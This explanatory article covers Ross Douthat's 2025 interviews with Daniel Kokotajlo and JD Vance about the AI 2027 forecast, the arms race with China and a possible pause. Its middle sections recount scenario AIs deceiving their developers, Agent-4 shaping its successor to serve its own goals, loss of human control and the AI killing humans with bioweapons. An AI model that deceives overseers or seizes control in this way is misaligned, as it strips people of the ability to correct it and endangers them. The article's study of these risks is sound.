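# Ross Douthat's interviews with Daniel Kokotajlo and JD Vance on AI 2027, May 2025

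## The AI 2027 forecast and Kokotajlo's interview of 15 May 2025

In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat's New York Times podcast, "Interesting Times", carried two interviews that touched on AI 2027, a forecast about artificial intelligence. The first, on 15 May, was with Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecast's lead author. Four days later Douthat recorded an interview in Rome with JD Vance, the Vice President of the United States, which came out on 21 May. Vance had not listened to the earlier episode, but *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes him as saying he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on".

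*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, narrates month by month how AI companies might build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In one ending, a small group of people keeps control of the AIs and poverty disappears. In the other, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030.

### The authors, their first readers and the host

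Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher and later worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He confirmed to Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* that he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop.

Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the scenario's content with Kokotajlo, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. Dean, who was then a master's student at Harvard, specialises in forecasting AI chip supply. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it livelier. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described this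 as part-time volunteer work and took no credit for the forecast.

The group wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It drew on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which 8 to 14 people simulate the arrival of advanced AI. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the story, which the AI Futures Project chose as the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most of what Kokotajlo and Douthat later argued about happens after that date.

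The AI Futures Project wrote on its blog that, within a few weeks of AI 2027's release, almost a million people had visited the website and members of the team had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Kokotajlo appeared on the Times's technology podcast "Hard Fork" and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. He and Lifland had spoken to the law and national security outlet Lawfare as early as 15 April. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is an hour-long discussion of the scenario for a policy audience. By mid-May, people in Washington could have come across AI 2027 in several ways other than through Douthat.

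Douthat is a political conservative and a Catholic who often writes about religion. The economist Tyler Cowen introduced him to an audience as the youngest op-ed columnist the Times had ever had (Cowen (2018), in *Ross Douthat on Narrative and Religion*), and their conversation ranged from theology to the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On "Interesting Times", which was new in the spring of 2025, Douthat interviews one guest at length. He questions people whose view of the world he finds important, whether or not he shares it. He told Kokotajlo that he had read the scenario quickly when it came out and had about two hours of dark thoughts. His attention then turned to tariffs, the new pope and his children.

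### From automated coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo began with AI agents, which he compared to remote workers. A person gives the agent a task, and it browses the web or writes and runs code, then returns some minutes later with the task done. He expected such agents to be able to do the job of software engineers by early 2027. Coding would come first because the companies are concentrating on it. Most other jobs would be safe at that stage, though Kokotajlo agreed when Douthat added, "For 18 months."

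Next the companies automate the rest of AI research. AI systems then do the work of improving AI, so progress speeds up, and the better systems that result speed it up again. This is the "intelligence explosion" that gives the forecast its drama. Kokotajlo thought it could carry the world from systems not very different from those of 2025 to superintelligence in a year or less. The written scenario has dates for each step on the way:

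| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all the cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
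| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

AI 2027 uses a multiplier to measure the acceleration of progress on algorithms alone. At a multiplier of 10, a company makes ten weeks of such progress in one week. OpenBrain, the fictional American company that leads the race, reaches a multiplier of 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when it runs 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4. About half of AI progress comes from added computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

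This compression is one of the most contested parts of the forecast. The group estimated that humans working without AI help would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and the scenario fits that work into roughly one year. Steve Newman, an early critic whom the AI Futures Project answered on its blog, appealed to Amdahl's law: if a fraction *s* of a job cannot go any faster, the whole job can never speed up by more than a factor of 1/*s*. If even 2% of AI research stayed at human speed, the whole could speed up at most fiftyfold. The group endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once an AI beats the best humans at every research task, no part of the work has to stay at human speed, and the real limit is the computing power available for experiments. He thought that much better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same hardware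 more than a hundred times as useful. He extrapolated that figure from the gap between average and excellent human researchers to a range where nobody has data, and he allowed that shortages of computing power could matter a great deal.

Early in the interview, Kokotajlo said that things could go faster or slower than in the scenario, and that his own guess had already moved to 2028. (The group has since revised its dates again.) The year in the title was the group's mode, the single most likely year. Its medians, the dates by which it put the chance at 50%, were somewhat later, partly because of possible disruptions. The group gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story about the most likely course of events would leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

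Douthat asked how a society of people without jobs gets richer. Kokotajlo answered that each automated job is a loss to the worker and a saving to the employer, and that across a whole economy the savings bring lower prices and very fast growth. Douthat objected that workers displaced by earlier waves of automation had found new work. Kokotajlo replied that this time AI could do the new jobs too. (The copy of the transcript on the University of Maryland's computer science site prints this reply as part of Douthat's question, but the argument is plainly Kokotajlo's.) Kokotajlo imagined that people would protest and that companies and governments would "buy them off with handouts".

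Robots come next, along with special economic zones, where the government waives its usual rules so that AI systems can direct the building of factories. In AI 2027, these zones open in 2028. Kokotajlo asked Douthat to imagine a president whose AI advisers promise to transform the economy in one year without regulations or in ten years with them, while China presses ahead. He thought the president would be very sympathetic to their argument.

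### Deceptive AI and the two endings

In the scenario, the AI systems have meanwhile been developing goals that their developers did not intend, a problem called misalignment. Kokotajlo explained that developers do not write an AI's goals into its code. They train a large neural network, and any goals it has grow out of what the training rewards. He compared the AI to a call centre worker who seems to want to solve the customer's problem but is paid for something else. OpenBrain grades its systems mostly on how impressive their research is and adds some training in honesty. It cannot look inside a system to check whether an answer is honest, so it can only penalise the lies it catches, and a system that has learned to look honest scores as well as one that is honest.

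Kokotajlo described the branch point as a choice between an easy fix and a thorough one, after researchers at OpenBrain find warning signs that their AI systems are deceiving them. He placed this in the third quarter of 2027. In AI 2027, the signs appear in September, but the decision comes in October, after a whistleblower has gone to the New York Times and a committee of company and government representatives has taken over supervision. The committee splits 6–4, and the scenario has a different ending for each outcome of the vote.

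If the oversight committee votes to carry on, OpenBrain makes some quick repairs and the warning signs disappear, but the deception continues. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. The result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. In the AI Futures Project's account, factories in the economic zones are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and in mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons because the remaining humans are in the way of its expansion.

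If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains weaker systems that reason in plain English, so that people can read their thinking. In this "slowdown ending", superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

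Douthat remarked that the happier ending was also a strange world, and seemed hard to reconcile with representative democracy. Kokotajlo thought the problem was worse. He said rulers have always needed their people for wealth and soldiers, and superintelligence would supply both without them. Whoever commanded the one to three "armies" of superintelligences would hold that power, and in 2025 that would have been a company's chief executive. He offered the American military as an alternative model, a powerful hierarchy that still answers to elected politicians. He said leaders of the AI companies had for years discussed the dangers of losing control of AI and of a dictatorship by whoever stays in control, and that OpenAI's handling of both was part of why he left.

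### The arms race

Rivalry with China is the reason governments in the forecast keep agreeing to what the AI systems propose. Kokotajlo described a hypothetical in which the United States and China both have superintelligence, but one keeps it "locked up in a box" while the other uses it to design factories and weapons. After about a year, he said, the country that deployed its systems would have complete technological dominance. If that country were China, the best products would be Chinese, and fleets of stealth drones could overwhelm the American armed forces. Perhaps new laser arrays could shoot down American nuclear missiles, which would undermine deterrence. Douthat compared the mood to the worst of the Cold War, when each side feared a first strike, and Kokotajlo agreed.

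This resembles the race argument, the claim that a country cannot safely pause because its rival would continue and come to dominate it. A pause here means deliberately halting development of more capable AI, whether by one country alone or by several under an agreement. Kokotajlo's hypothetical is narrower. In it, both countries already have superintelligence and one declines to use it, which leaves open whether either should have built it. The hypothetical also assumes that each country controls its own systems. In the race ending neither does, and the country that deploys fastest hands its factories and weapons to an AI that will turn on it.

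The hypothetical is also about one side holding back alone, but the scenario includes attempts at a mutual pause. In November 2027 of the race ending, the Chinese leader, who is behind and frightened by evidence of misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leadership asks the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race goes on. In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause, but the attempt fails because neither government trusts the available ways to check that the other is keeping an agreement. According to the AI Futures Project, the two countries sign a treaty only in the summer of 2028, after their AI systems have negotiated it.

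Kokotajlo broke off his account of the arms race to say that AI 2027 "is a forecast, but it's not a recommendation" and that such a course would be quite bad for humanity. The website carries the same warning about both endings, although the group endorses slowing down over racing. In the interview, Kokotajlo wanted more time and democratic oversight of AI, but he did not say who should pause, when, or how anyone would check. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that a later essay from his group argues for delaying superintelligence to 2040.

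### Douthat's objections

Douthat said he was most sceptical of the timeline. He argued that even a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot plumber would still need land and supply chains, which humans control. He would bet on five to ten years between the design and large numbers of factories. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster. He cited the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories into bomber factories in a couple of years, and said superintelligent managers might need six months to a year. He added that the difference would matter less than Douthat supposed. If the AI systems were deceiving a government that was pleased with them, five years would go much the same way as one, and he asked how anybody would use the extra time to turn things around.

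The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on building the factories in record time. It does depend on the deception lasting five years, which gives people more chances to notice it. The quick timetable depends on the government removing its own rules, which Kokotajlo explained largely by fear of China. If the United States and China reached an agreement, zoning boards would have much more say over construction.

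Douthat also saw hope in hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. The Times had reported that some of the newest models were better at mathematics but hallucinated more, and he wondered whether such trade-offs would limit how far the technology could go. Kokotajlo distinguished mistakes, which he thought made up the vast majority of hallucinations, from lies, where there is evidence that the model knew a statement was false and made it anyway. He expected obstacles on the way to superintelligence but did not really answer the question about trade-offs. He said he was glad the lies were showing up early, because companies still had a couple of years to find out whether their fixes solved the problem or covered it up. In April, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained had pressed the group on a similar point, arguing that a system that succeeds 80% of the time, one of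 the thresholds in the group's timelines forecast, is far too unreliable to act alone where errors have serious consequences.

Douthat also doubted that people would want the machines. He said a robot plumber might never be much better than a human one, and that he would keep hiring a human research assistant even if an AI were superior in some respects. Kokotajlo said only that this was hard to predict and that he stood by his guess about the pace. He could have added that in the scenario the decisive work happens inside one company and later inside the military, where consumers' preferences matter little. Those preferences would matter more if AI companies had to sell widely to raise money. The policy writer Anton Leicht had argued that companies would have to, and the group answered that private demonstrations to investors could keep the money coming for the year an intelligence explosion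 takes.

The two were closer on the limits of what intelligence can achieve. Douthat said that an AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency does not thereby control a democracy. Kokotajlo completely agreed, and said his group had gone case by case. The group holds that the plot of its written scenario would work even if Agent-5 lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist.

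Douthat argued that governments are bad at regulating against dangers nobody has yet lived through, so people who want limits on AI should perhaps be "rooting for" an accident in which an AI in charge of some safety system makes an error and many people die. Kokotajlo would not hope for deaths, but he accepted the premise. He said it made the situation so frightening because once the disaster he feared has happened, it is too late to learn from it. Small cases of AI systems lying to users help researchers, but no one dies from them, and he did not expect them to prompt a government to act.

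### Douthat's newsletter of 16 May

The day after the episode, Douthat (2025), in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, told his readers that he was not taking his family to a bunker in Alaska. He still thought the forecast deserved to be taken seriously, first because AI had lately exceeded many observers' expectations. He wrote that aggressive predictions, including Kokotajlo's own from 2021, had tended to be better guides than cautious ones. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT. This record is good evidence that Kokotajlo reads trends in AI well, but weaker evidence about 2027 and after, when by his group's own account the scenario stops following existing trends and starts to depend on AI speeding up AI research.

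Douthat's next reason does not depend on the forecast being right. Even a slower pace would bring milder versions of the same two problems: a growing sense that people are obsolete, and a possible major disaster if AI systems run amok.

Douthat ended by writing that many of the people who run the industry hold visions as radical as Kokotajlo's. He called it a notable fact about the age that leading capitalists think they may be "conjuring gods or demons", even if they are deluded. He based this partly on his interview with Kokotajlo, who had said that the leaders of AI research were "definitely expecting the human race to be superseded", and that it was extremely common among them to imagine superintelligences running everything while humans sip margaritas. Just before that, Kokotajlo had warned against taking such people's words at face value and said he did not know what they really thought.

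## What Vance told Douthat about AI and a pause

Vance was in Rome to lead the American delegation to Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, and he offered Douthat an interview there. They spoke on 19 May 2025 in the US Embassy to the Vatican, Douthat wrote when he published an excerpt. Vance had met the pope privately earlier that day.

Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) lasts an hour and six minutes and is mostly about faith, immigration, the courts and trade. AI comes up near the end. After a shorter exchange about jobs, about four and a half minutes cover Vance's worries about AI, the remark about "the paper" and the question about a pause. Douthat's published excerpt has nothing on AI, and Catholic World Report's *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) has two short paragraphs on it.

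### Vance's position before Rome

Vance had already given a major speech on AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, during his first foreign trip as vice president. He told world leaders and executives that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four priorities: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making its growth good for workers. According to The Washington Times (2025), Vance said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. He conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", a line that *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) highlights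 with approval.

During the 2024 campaign, Nicholas Welch had written in a profile for the newsletter ChinaTalk that Vance took it as an axiom that China was "the biggest threat" to the United States. Welch also quoted Vance at a Senate hearing that July, where Vance worried that when the heads of large technology companies warn of terrible dangers and ask for regulation, the rules will protect those companies from competitors.

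When AI 2027 came out, Vance already saw China as America's main rival and wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, so the scenario's idea of a race was not new to him.

### Bank tellers and truck drivers

Douthat turned to AI from the subject of the pope, who had taken the name Leo partly in reference to Leo XIII and the Catholic response to the industrial era. He asked Vance how likely AI was to drive an economic revolution while the administration was in office. He mentioned that the podcast's last guest had been prophesying imminent doom, but set the apocalyptic risks aside and asked how much Vance worried about downsides on a cultural scale, such as people's sense of their own obsolescence.

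The blogger thezvi reprinted nearly all of Vance's reply in *AI #117*, using the Times's edited transcript. Vance began with jobs, saying that new technology disrupts some but more often makes workers more productive. His standard example was the bank teller. He said people in the 1970s predicted that cash machines would put huge numbers of tellers out of work, but we have "more bank tellers today than we did when the A.T ...", and they earn "pretty good wages relative to other folks in the economy".

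The first half of that is just about true. A bank on Long Island installed the first American cash machine in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. The government counted 607,960 in May 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the number at 339,200 in 2025. So there were somewhat more tellers when Vance spoke than when the machines arrived, but 44% fewer than in 2007. The bureau expects 294,500 in 2035, roughly the 1970 level.

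(Anyone repeating this check should be careful with FRED's *Employed full time*, a series that covers only full-time tellers. It has 342,000 of them in 2007, almost the same as the bureau's figure for all tellers in 2025, and comparing the two would hide the whole decline.)

The claim about wages is wrong, at least for the typical teller. In May 2025 the median teller earned $43,030 a year, while the median for all occupations was $50,980.

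The bureau says teller jobs grew because banks kept opening branches, then declined as customers moved to online banking, branches closed, and machines began to take over more of the work in those that remained. Cash machines left tellers with plenty to do for their first forty years, but that period is a poor guide to AI that could also do the new jobs, as Kokotajlo expected it would.

Douthat pointed out that Vance was predicting slow change compared with other people's predictions. Vance agreed that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change", so he had not adopted the timetable in AI 2027.

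Vance also thought truck drivers might spend less time staring at a highway and more on the last mile of delivery, and so get more sleep and higher wages. He did not explain why companies would employ as many drivers if trucks no longer needed them on the highway, and thezvi found the argument hard to take seriously.

### Chatbots, cybersecurity and space

Vance said his real worries were about "pretty much everything noneconomic". He spent longest on loneliness. He thought dating apps had already made it harder for young men and women to talk to each other, so fewer of them were marrying and starting families. He worried that AI could make this worse, because millions of American teenagers might come to prefer chatbots, which offer a "dopamine rush", over other people, who have wants and needs of their own. He had discussed the subject with the pope that day.

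On defence and technology, Vance said that cybersecurity could "very soon" cease to exist and that bank accounts could no longer be safe. He said AI might also be used in space to make communications systems hostile or useless. These warnings seem slightly at odds with the slow change he expected in the economy, but they don't contradict it, because AI could learn to break into banks well before it replaces their workers.

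These worries are all about harmful products or new weapons, with some person or company still in charge of the AI. Vance was not describing AI systems with goals of their own.

### The paper and the pause

Vance summed up by saying he was worried about "this stuff" and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He said he had not listened to the podcast and seemed about to continue, but Douthat interrupted to say that Vance had got the gist if he had read the paper. Douthat then moved on to his last question about AI, and Vance never said what he thought of the paper.

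The paper was almost certainly AI 2027, since Douthat had mentioned Kokotajlo, his previous guest, a few minutes earlier, and Kokotajlo's episode was about AI 2027. But Vance did not name the paper or its author, or say when he had read it, whether he had read all of it, or whether it had changed his mind about anything. He had not heard the episode, so he was not replying to Kokotajlo's arguments in it.

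Douthat asked whether the US government would be capable of "taking a pause" if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way. He excluded "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, so he was asking about something milder than the race ending of AI 2027. Before Vance answered, Douthat began to raise one difficulty himself, "the arms race component". Until then, Vance had talked about defence but had not mentioned China or an arms race in his answers about AI.

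Vance said he didn't know, and called it a good question. He then gave his reason, taking up Douthat's phrase. Part of the arms race was that if the United States paused, China might not, "and then we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?" (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China.)

Vance's answer neither supported a pause nor refused to consider one. Its tone still differed from that of the Paris speech. Asked about losing control of AI, he did not dismiss the premise or complain about hand-wringing. But "I don't know" committed him to very little, and Douthat had asked a polite hypothetical about a mild scenario.

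Vance then changed the subject to the Church. He said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership", at least on a full scale, through the changes AI would bring, but that the Church was. He called this one of his prayers for Leo's papacy. A pope might persuade people that a pause was right, but he could not by himself settle Vance's worry about whether China would join it.

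### The race argument

Vance put his concern as questions and did not draw a conclusion from them. Written out in full, the argument he was gesturing at goes like this:

1. If the United States pauses, China will carry on.
2. If China carries on alone, it will overtake the United States and use AI to dominate it.
3. Chinese domination would be worse than whatever the pause was meant to prevent.
4. So the United States cannot afford to pause.

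Vance raised the first two steps as possibilities, and "enslaved" suggests that he might accept the third.

Whether China would keep developing AI during a US pause depends largely on what its leaders believe about the danger. In the race ending of AI 2027, they are behind and frightened, and they ask for a treaty. That scenario is fictional, but Vance also gave no evidence that China would keep going.

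Whether China would overtake the United States depends on how long the pause is and how far ahead America starts. A country six months ahead can pause for three months and stay ahead, unless its rival speeds up. In Paris, Vance had called the United States "the leader in AI", according to an extract in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. If he was right, the United States had room for at least a short pause.

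The weakest part of both Vance's argument and Kokotajlo's hypothetical is the assumption that China's AI would do what China wanted. Douthat had asked about AI that was getting out of control. If American companies are losing control of their AI, and Chinese companies build theirs in much the same way, Chinese companies may well lose control too. Then nobody would be living under Chinese AI in the sense Vance meant, and if America kept racing, it would add a second system that might escape.

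The illustrative numbers below make it easier to see how much this matters. They score four outcomes for the United States, and China's scores are the mirror image. Loss of control scores 0 for everyone.

| What the two countries do | US score if racing is safe | US score if racing has a 40% chance of ending in loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| The US races alone | 4 | 2.4 |
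| The US pauses alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.6 |

If racing is safe, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China can reason the same way, so both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the strongest form of the argument for racing.

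A 40% chance of disaster cuts the scores for racing by 40%. If China pauses, the United States now gets 3 by pausing and only 2.4 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gets it 0.6 instead of 0. Each country now does best by matching the other's choice. With these scores, the change happens once the chance of losing control passes 25%, because racing alone then scores less than 3.

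This is why verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement, matters so much. Suppose the United States thinks China will pause with probability *q*. Pausing is then worth 3*q*, and racing is worth 2.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), so pausing is better if *q* is above one half. A president who thinks China is 30% likely to pause should race. If inspections raise that to 80%, the same president should pause, even if their opinion of China's intentions hasn't improved.

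If racing were safe, an agreement would need penalties as well as verification. Pausing would be worth 3*q* and racing 3*q* + 1, so racing would be the better choice even with perfect inspections. Both governments also have to take the danger seriously. If China's leaders put the chance of losing control at 10%, they would expect 3.6 from racing while America paused, and they would be tempted to cheat.

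Vance talked only about a one-sided pause, the row where the United States scores 0. Even thezvi, who takes the danger of losing control very seriously, conceded that this was a lot to ask. Neither Vance nor Douthat raised the different proposal of an agreed pause with inspections. In Paris, Vance had cautioned against coordinating with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*), but agreeing to stop developing AI is different from agreeing to develop it together.

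The table is also too pessimistic about one-sided pauses in some ways. It treats the choice as final, but a country that caught its rival cheating could start again. If it found out quickly, it would lose some of its lead but not the whole contest. The table also gives Chinese domination the same low score as loss of control. Someone who thought domination was bad but far better than extinction might give it 0.8. If a country racing alone could also be more careful, with only a 20% chance of losing control, pausing alone would be worth 0.64, slightly more than the 0.6 from joining the race. That result depends on fairly generous numbers, though.

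Finally, the table treats each country as a single player that can stop when it decides to. In the United States, private companies are building the systems, so the government would have to make all of them comply with a pause. Douthat had asked whether the government was capable of that, but Vance addressed whether it would be wise. Neither man discussed what powers the administration would use to halt the companies.

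## How commentators read the exchange

Most newsrooms focused on an earlier part of the Vance interview, in which he criticized Chief Justice John Roberts. Roberts had said that month that courts decide cases but also check the excesses of Congress and the executive. Vance called this a "profoundly wrong sentiment". Axios covered the criticism in *Vance says Chief Justice "wrong" on judiciary's role in checking executive branch* (2025). Kit Maher led with the same remark for CNN, as did Hannah Demissie (2025) for ABC News in *Vance says Roberts is 'profoundly wrong' about Supreme Court's role to check*.

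The Times also discussed the interview on its news podcast, "The Daily". The episode's blurb, *A Conversation With Vice President Vance* (The New York Times, 2025), lists faith, immigration, the law and "the partisan temptation to go too far", but not AI. The Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that Vance saw both benefits and drawbacks in AI and hoped for moral guidance from Pope Leo, but it did not mention AI 2027 or a pause in AI development.

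These choices were reasonable, since a vice president contradicting the chief justice is usually more newsworthy than one saying "I don't know" about a hypothetical. But they left the discussion of the pause largely to people who already had strong views about AI.

### Two newsletters

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote about the AI passage the day after the interview came out. He was pleasantly surprised and said Vance was "actually thinking about it for real". He thought Vance sounded like he was giving his own opinions when he talked about chatbots and loneliness, but not in the first half of the interview.

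Mowshowitz took Vance to be saying that he would agree to a pause if it was needed and China paused too. He called that an "opening bid", worth having as long as the United States was willing to ask China. This is more than Vance said. Vance asked whether China would pause, and he may have other objections that he didn't mention.

Mowshowitz also took the episode as a reason to write essays, because Ivanka Trump had read *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay on the race to superintelligence, and now the vice president had read AI 2027. Mowshowitz quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie, who argued that senior politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere, so people who know a subject should want to supply it. These two cases show that long essays can reach people in power, but they are little help in estimating the odds, because nobody hears about the essays that politicians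 didn't read.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI discuss it, was more cautious, calling it "an impressive feat" to get Vance to engage but still a long way from getting the administration to change its priorities. The commenter thought that AI 2027 had gone about as far as a document can by spreading on its own, and that Kokotajlo should now spend less time on research and more time meeting the hundred to a thousand most important people, learning what each of them believed and what politics allowed them to do.

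The journalist Matthew Yglesias was harder on Vance. In the Slow Boring article *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, he gave Vance credit for engaging with AI when Donald Trump and most Democrats did not, but concluded that "what he's saying doesn't really make sense". Yglesias thought Vance had answered the question about obsolescence like a venture capitalist. He argued that moving parts of the car industry's supply chain to Mexico also raised productivity, and that Vance would never accept that as an answer to the towns that lost the work. Because driverless taxis already operated in several American cities, Yglesias saw no technical reason why trucks would still need drivers for the last mile.

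He wanted politicians to deal with specific problems. For example, payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so if wages shrink as a share of the economy, both programmes run out of money sooner even as the country gets richer. He read Vance's answer as a pitch to people in the technology industry who feared that voters' worries would lead to regulation.

Yglesias did not discuss the paper or the pause. He acknowledged that AI might stall or bring global doom, but he judged Vance mainly by how well his answers would suit a large but otherwise normal economic transformation. Mowshowitz thought jobs were secondary, since governments could redistribute money or even create unproductive work. He cared most about whether people would stay in control of AI, so he gave more weight to Vance's four sentences about a pause than to his whole answer about bank tellers.

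Mowshowitz applied the same priorities to the Kokotajlo interview. He agreed with Kokotajlo that people should not count on sipping margaritas while superintelligent robots do the work. If that did happen, he argued, the AIs could help people find meaning in their lives, so that problem could wait, unlike the problem of keeping control. By that standard, Douthat opened with the less urgent problem when he asked Vance about people feeling obsolete.

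### Gyges and the reply

The main dispute about Vance's answer came in August 2025, when the blogger SE Gyges published a long critique of AI 2027 and then defended the critique on LessWrong. Gyges argued that readers take the scenario as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. Gyges used Vance as the example, writing that if AI 2027 was meant to make "the White House's point man on AI" take a pause seriously, it had "failed completely".

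Gyges blamed the way AI 2027 tells its story. The plot is driven by a race with a Chinese company, and the thriller elements distract from the material on safety. In the scenario, Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI might be aligned, so making AI safe becomes the same goal as making sure America wins. Only a reader who already cared about AI safety would conclude that safety was the point. Gyges added that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and beating China, "the pause loses 100 times out of 100", and that someone who wanted officials to resist regulation would offer them exactly that choice.

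Gyges traced the China theme to OpenAI, which benefits from talk of an arms race because such talk justifies government money and light regulation. Gyges thought Kokotajlo had absorbed his former employer's assumptions and could not see past them, but did not accuse him of promoting the company on purpose. If Gyges is right, Douthat relied too heavily on Kokotajlo as a guide to what the industry's leaders believe. But a company's financial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and Gyges accepted that people can be right for the wrong reasons.

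Another commenter called this an uncharitable reading of Vance. American policymakers had seen themselves as competing with China for more than a decade, and their usual response to any new technology was "we must beat China". They mostly saw AI, like drones, as a technology to lead in, and did not imagine a race to superintelligence. AI 2027 did not invent that race. The commenter therefore considered it a big accomplishment that a vice president did not immediately dismiss slowing down, and thought it suggested that Vance had some real understanding of how people could lose control of AI. The commenter also thought it was reasonable for Vance to ask whether China would pause too.

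S.K., a LessWrong user who had published a point-by-point response to the critique, objected that Gyges had the story's moral backwards. S.K. argued that in both endings China keeps going and ends up with a misaligned AI, and people survive only if the Americans slow down, so a reader who concludes that America must not slow down has misunderstood the story. S.K. conceded that if readers did take AI 2027 mainly as a story about China, Kokotajlo's mission had "mostly failed", and the fact that Vance had read it was a partial success that might be worse than a failure. Gyges agreed with that last point.

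In a LessWrong discussion about how far AI 2027 had succeeded, another commenter thought readers would draw nearly the opposite lesson from the one Gyges feared. In this commenter's view, the website pushes people towards the policies of the good ending, such as outside oversight of the leading company, by putting that ending behind a green button and the bad one behind a red button. It also has enough detail for a particular official, like the vice president, to imagine carrying out those policies.

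### What the authors said

*AGI probably not 2027*, a LessWrong page about Gyges's critique of AI 2027, includes comments by one of the scenario's authors, evidently Kokotajlo. He praised Gyges for reading the whole scenario carefully but disagreed with most of the critique.

Another user there had complained that the scenario was oddly flattering to Trump and Vance. Kokotajlo replied that many people wrongly believed it showed a competent government. He and his co-authors thought they had depicted an "incompetent, bumbling government" that lobbyists and chief executives capture, to a large extent even in the slowdown ending, and he was sorry this had not come through. He was not discussing Vance's own reading, but his apology supports Gyges's case a little, because Vance could easily have missed that criticism too and seen only an administration that manages a crisis and beats China.

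In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 had gone "mega viral" and that he thought it had helped the public debate. He also disagreed that the United States must wait to regulate AI at home until it is sure China will do the same. He thought China would be more likely to agree to a deal if America already had a good version of the rules in place, and that Americans wanted regulation whatever China did. This only partly answers Vance's worry, because a country that stopped developing AI altogether while it waited for a deal would still be taking the risk he described.

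### Testing the readings

If AI 2027 shaped Vance's answer, some of what he said should be hard to explain without it.

| What Vance talked about | Its place in AI 2027 | Where else it could have come from |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change and few lost jobs | The scenario has the opposite | Bank tellers are "the example I always give" |
| Less dating, and teenagers attached to chatbots | A minor detail at most | His views on the family, and his talk with the pope that day |
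| The end of cybersecurity | An early system, Agent-1, is a good hacker | A common worry in national security |
| China carrying on through an American pause | China keeps going in both endings | Douthat's mention of an arms race, and Vance's earlier views on China |
| AI getting out of control | The main danger | Douthat's question |

Vance spent longest on the worry that chatbots keep young people from dating, which has little to do with the AI 2027 scenario. It fits with the rest of the interview, in which he also told Douthat that Western societies had become "way too hostile to family formation", the Catholic News Agency reported.

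Vance mentioned none of the ideas that would have pointed clearly to the AI Futures Project's scenario, such as AI systems that shape their own successors. He may have been about to when Douthat interrupted.

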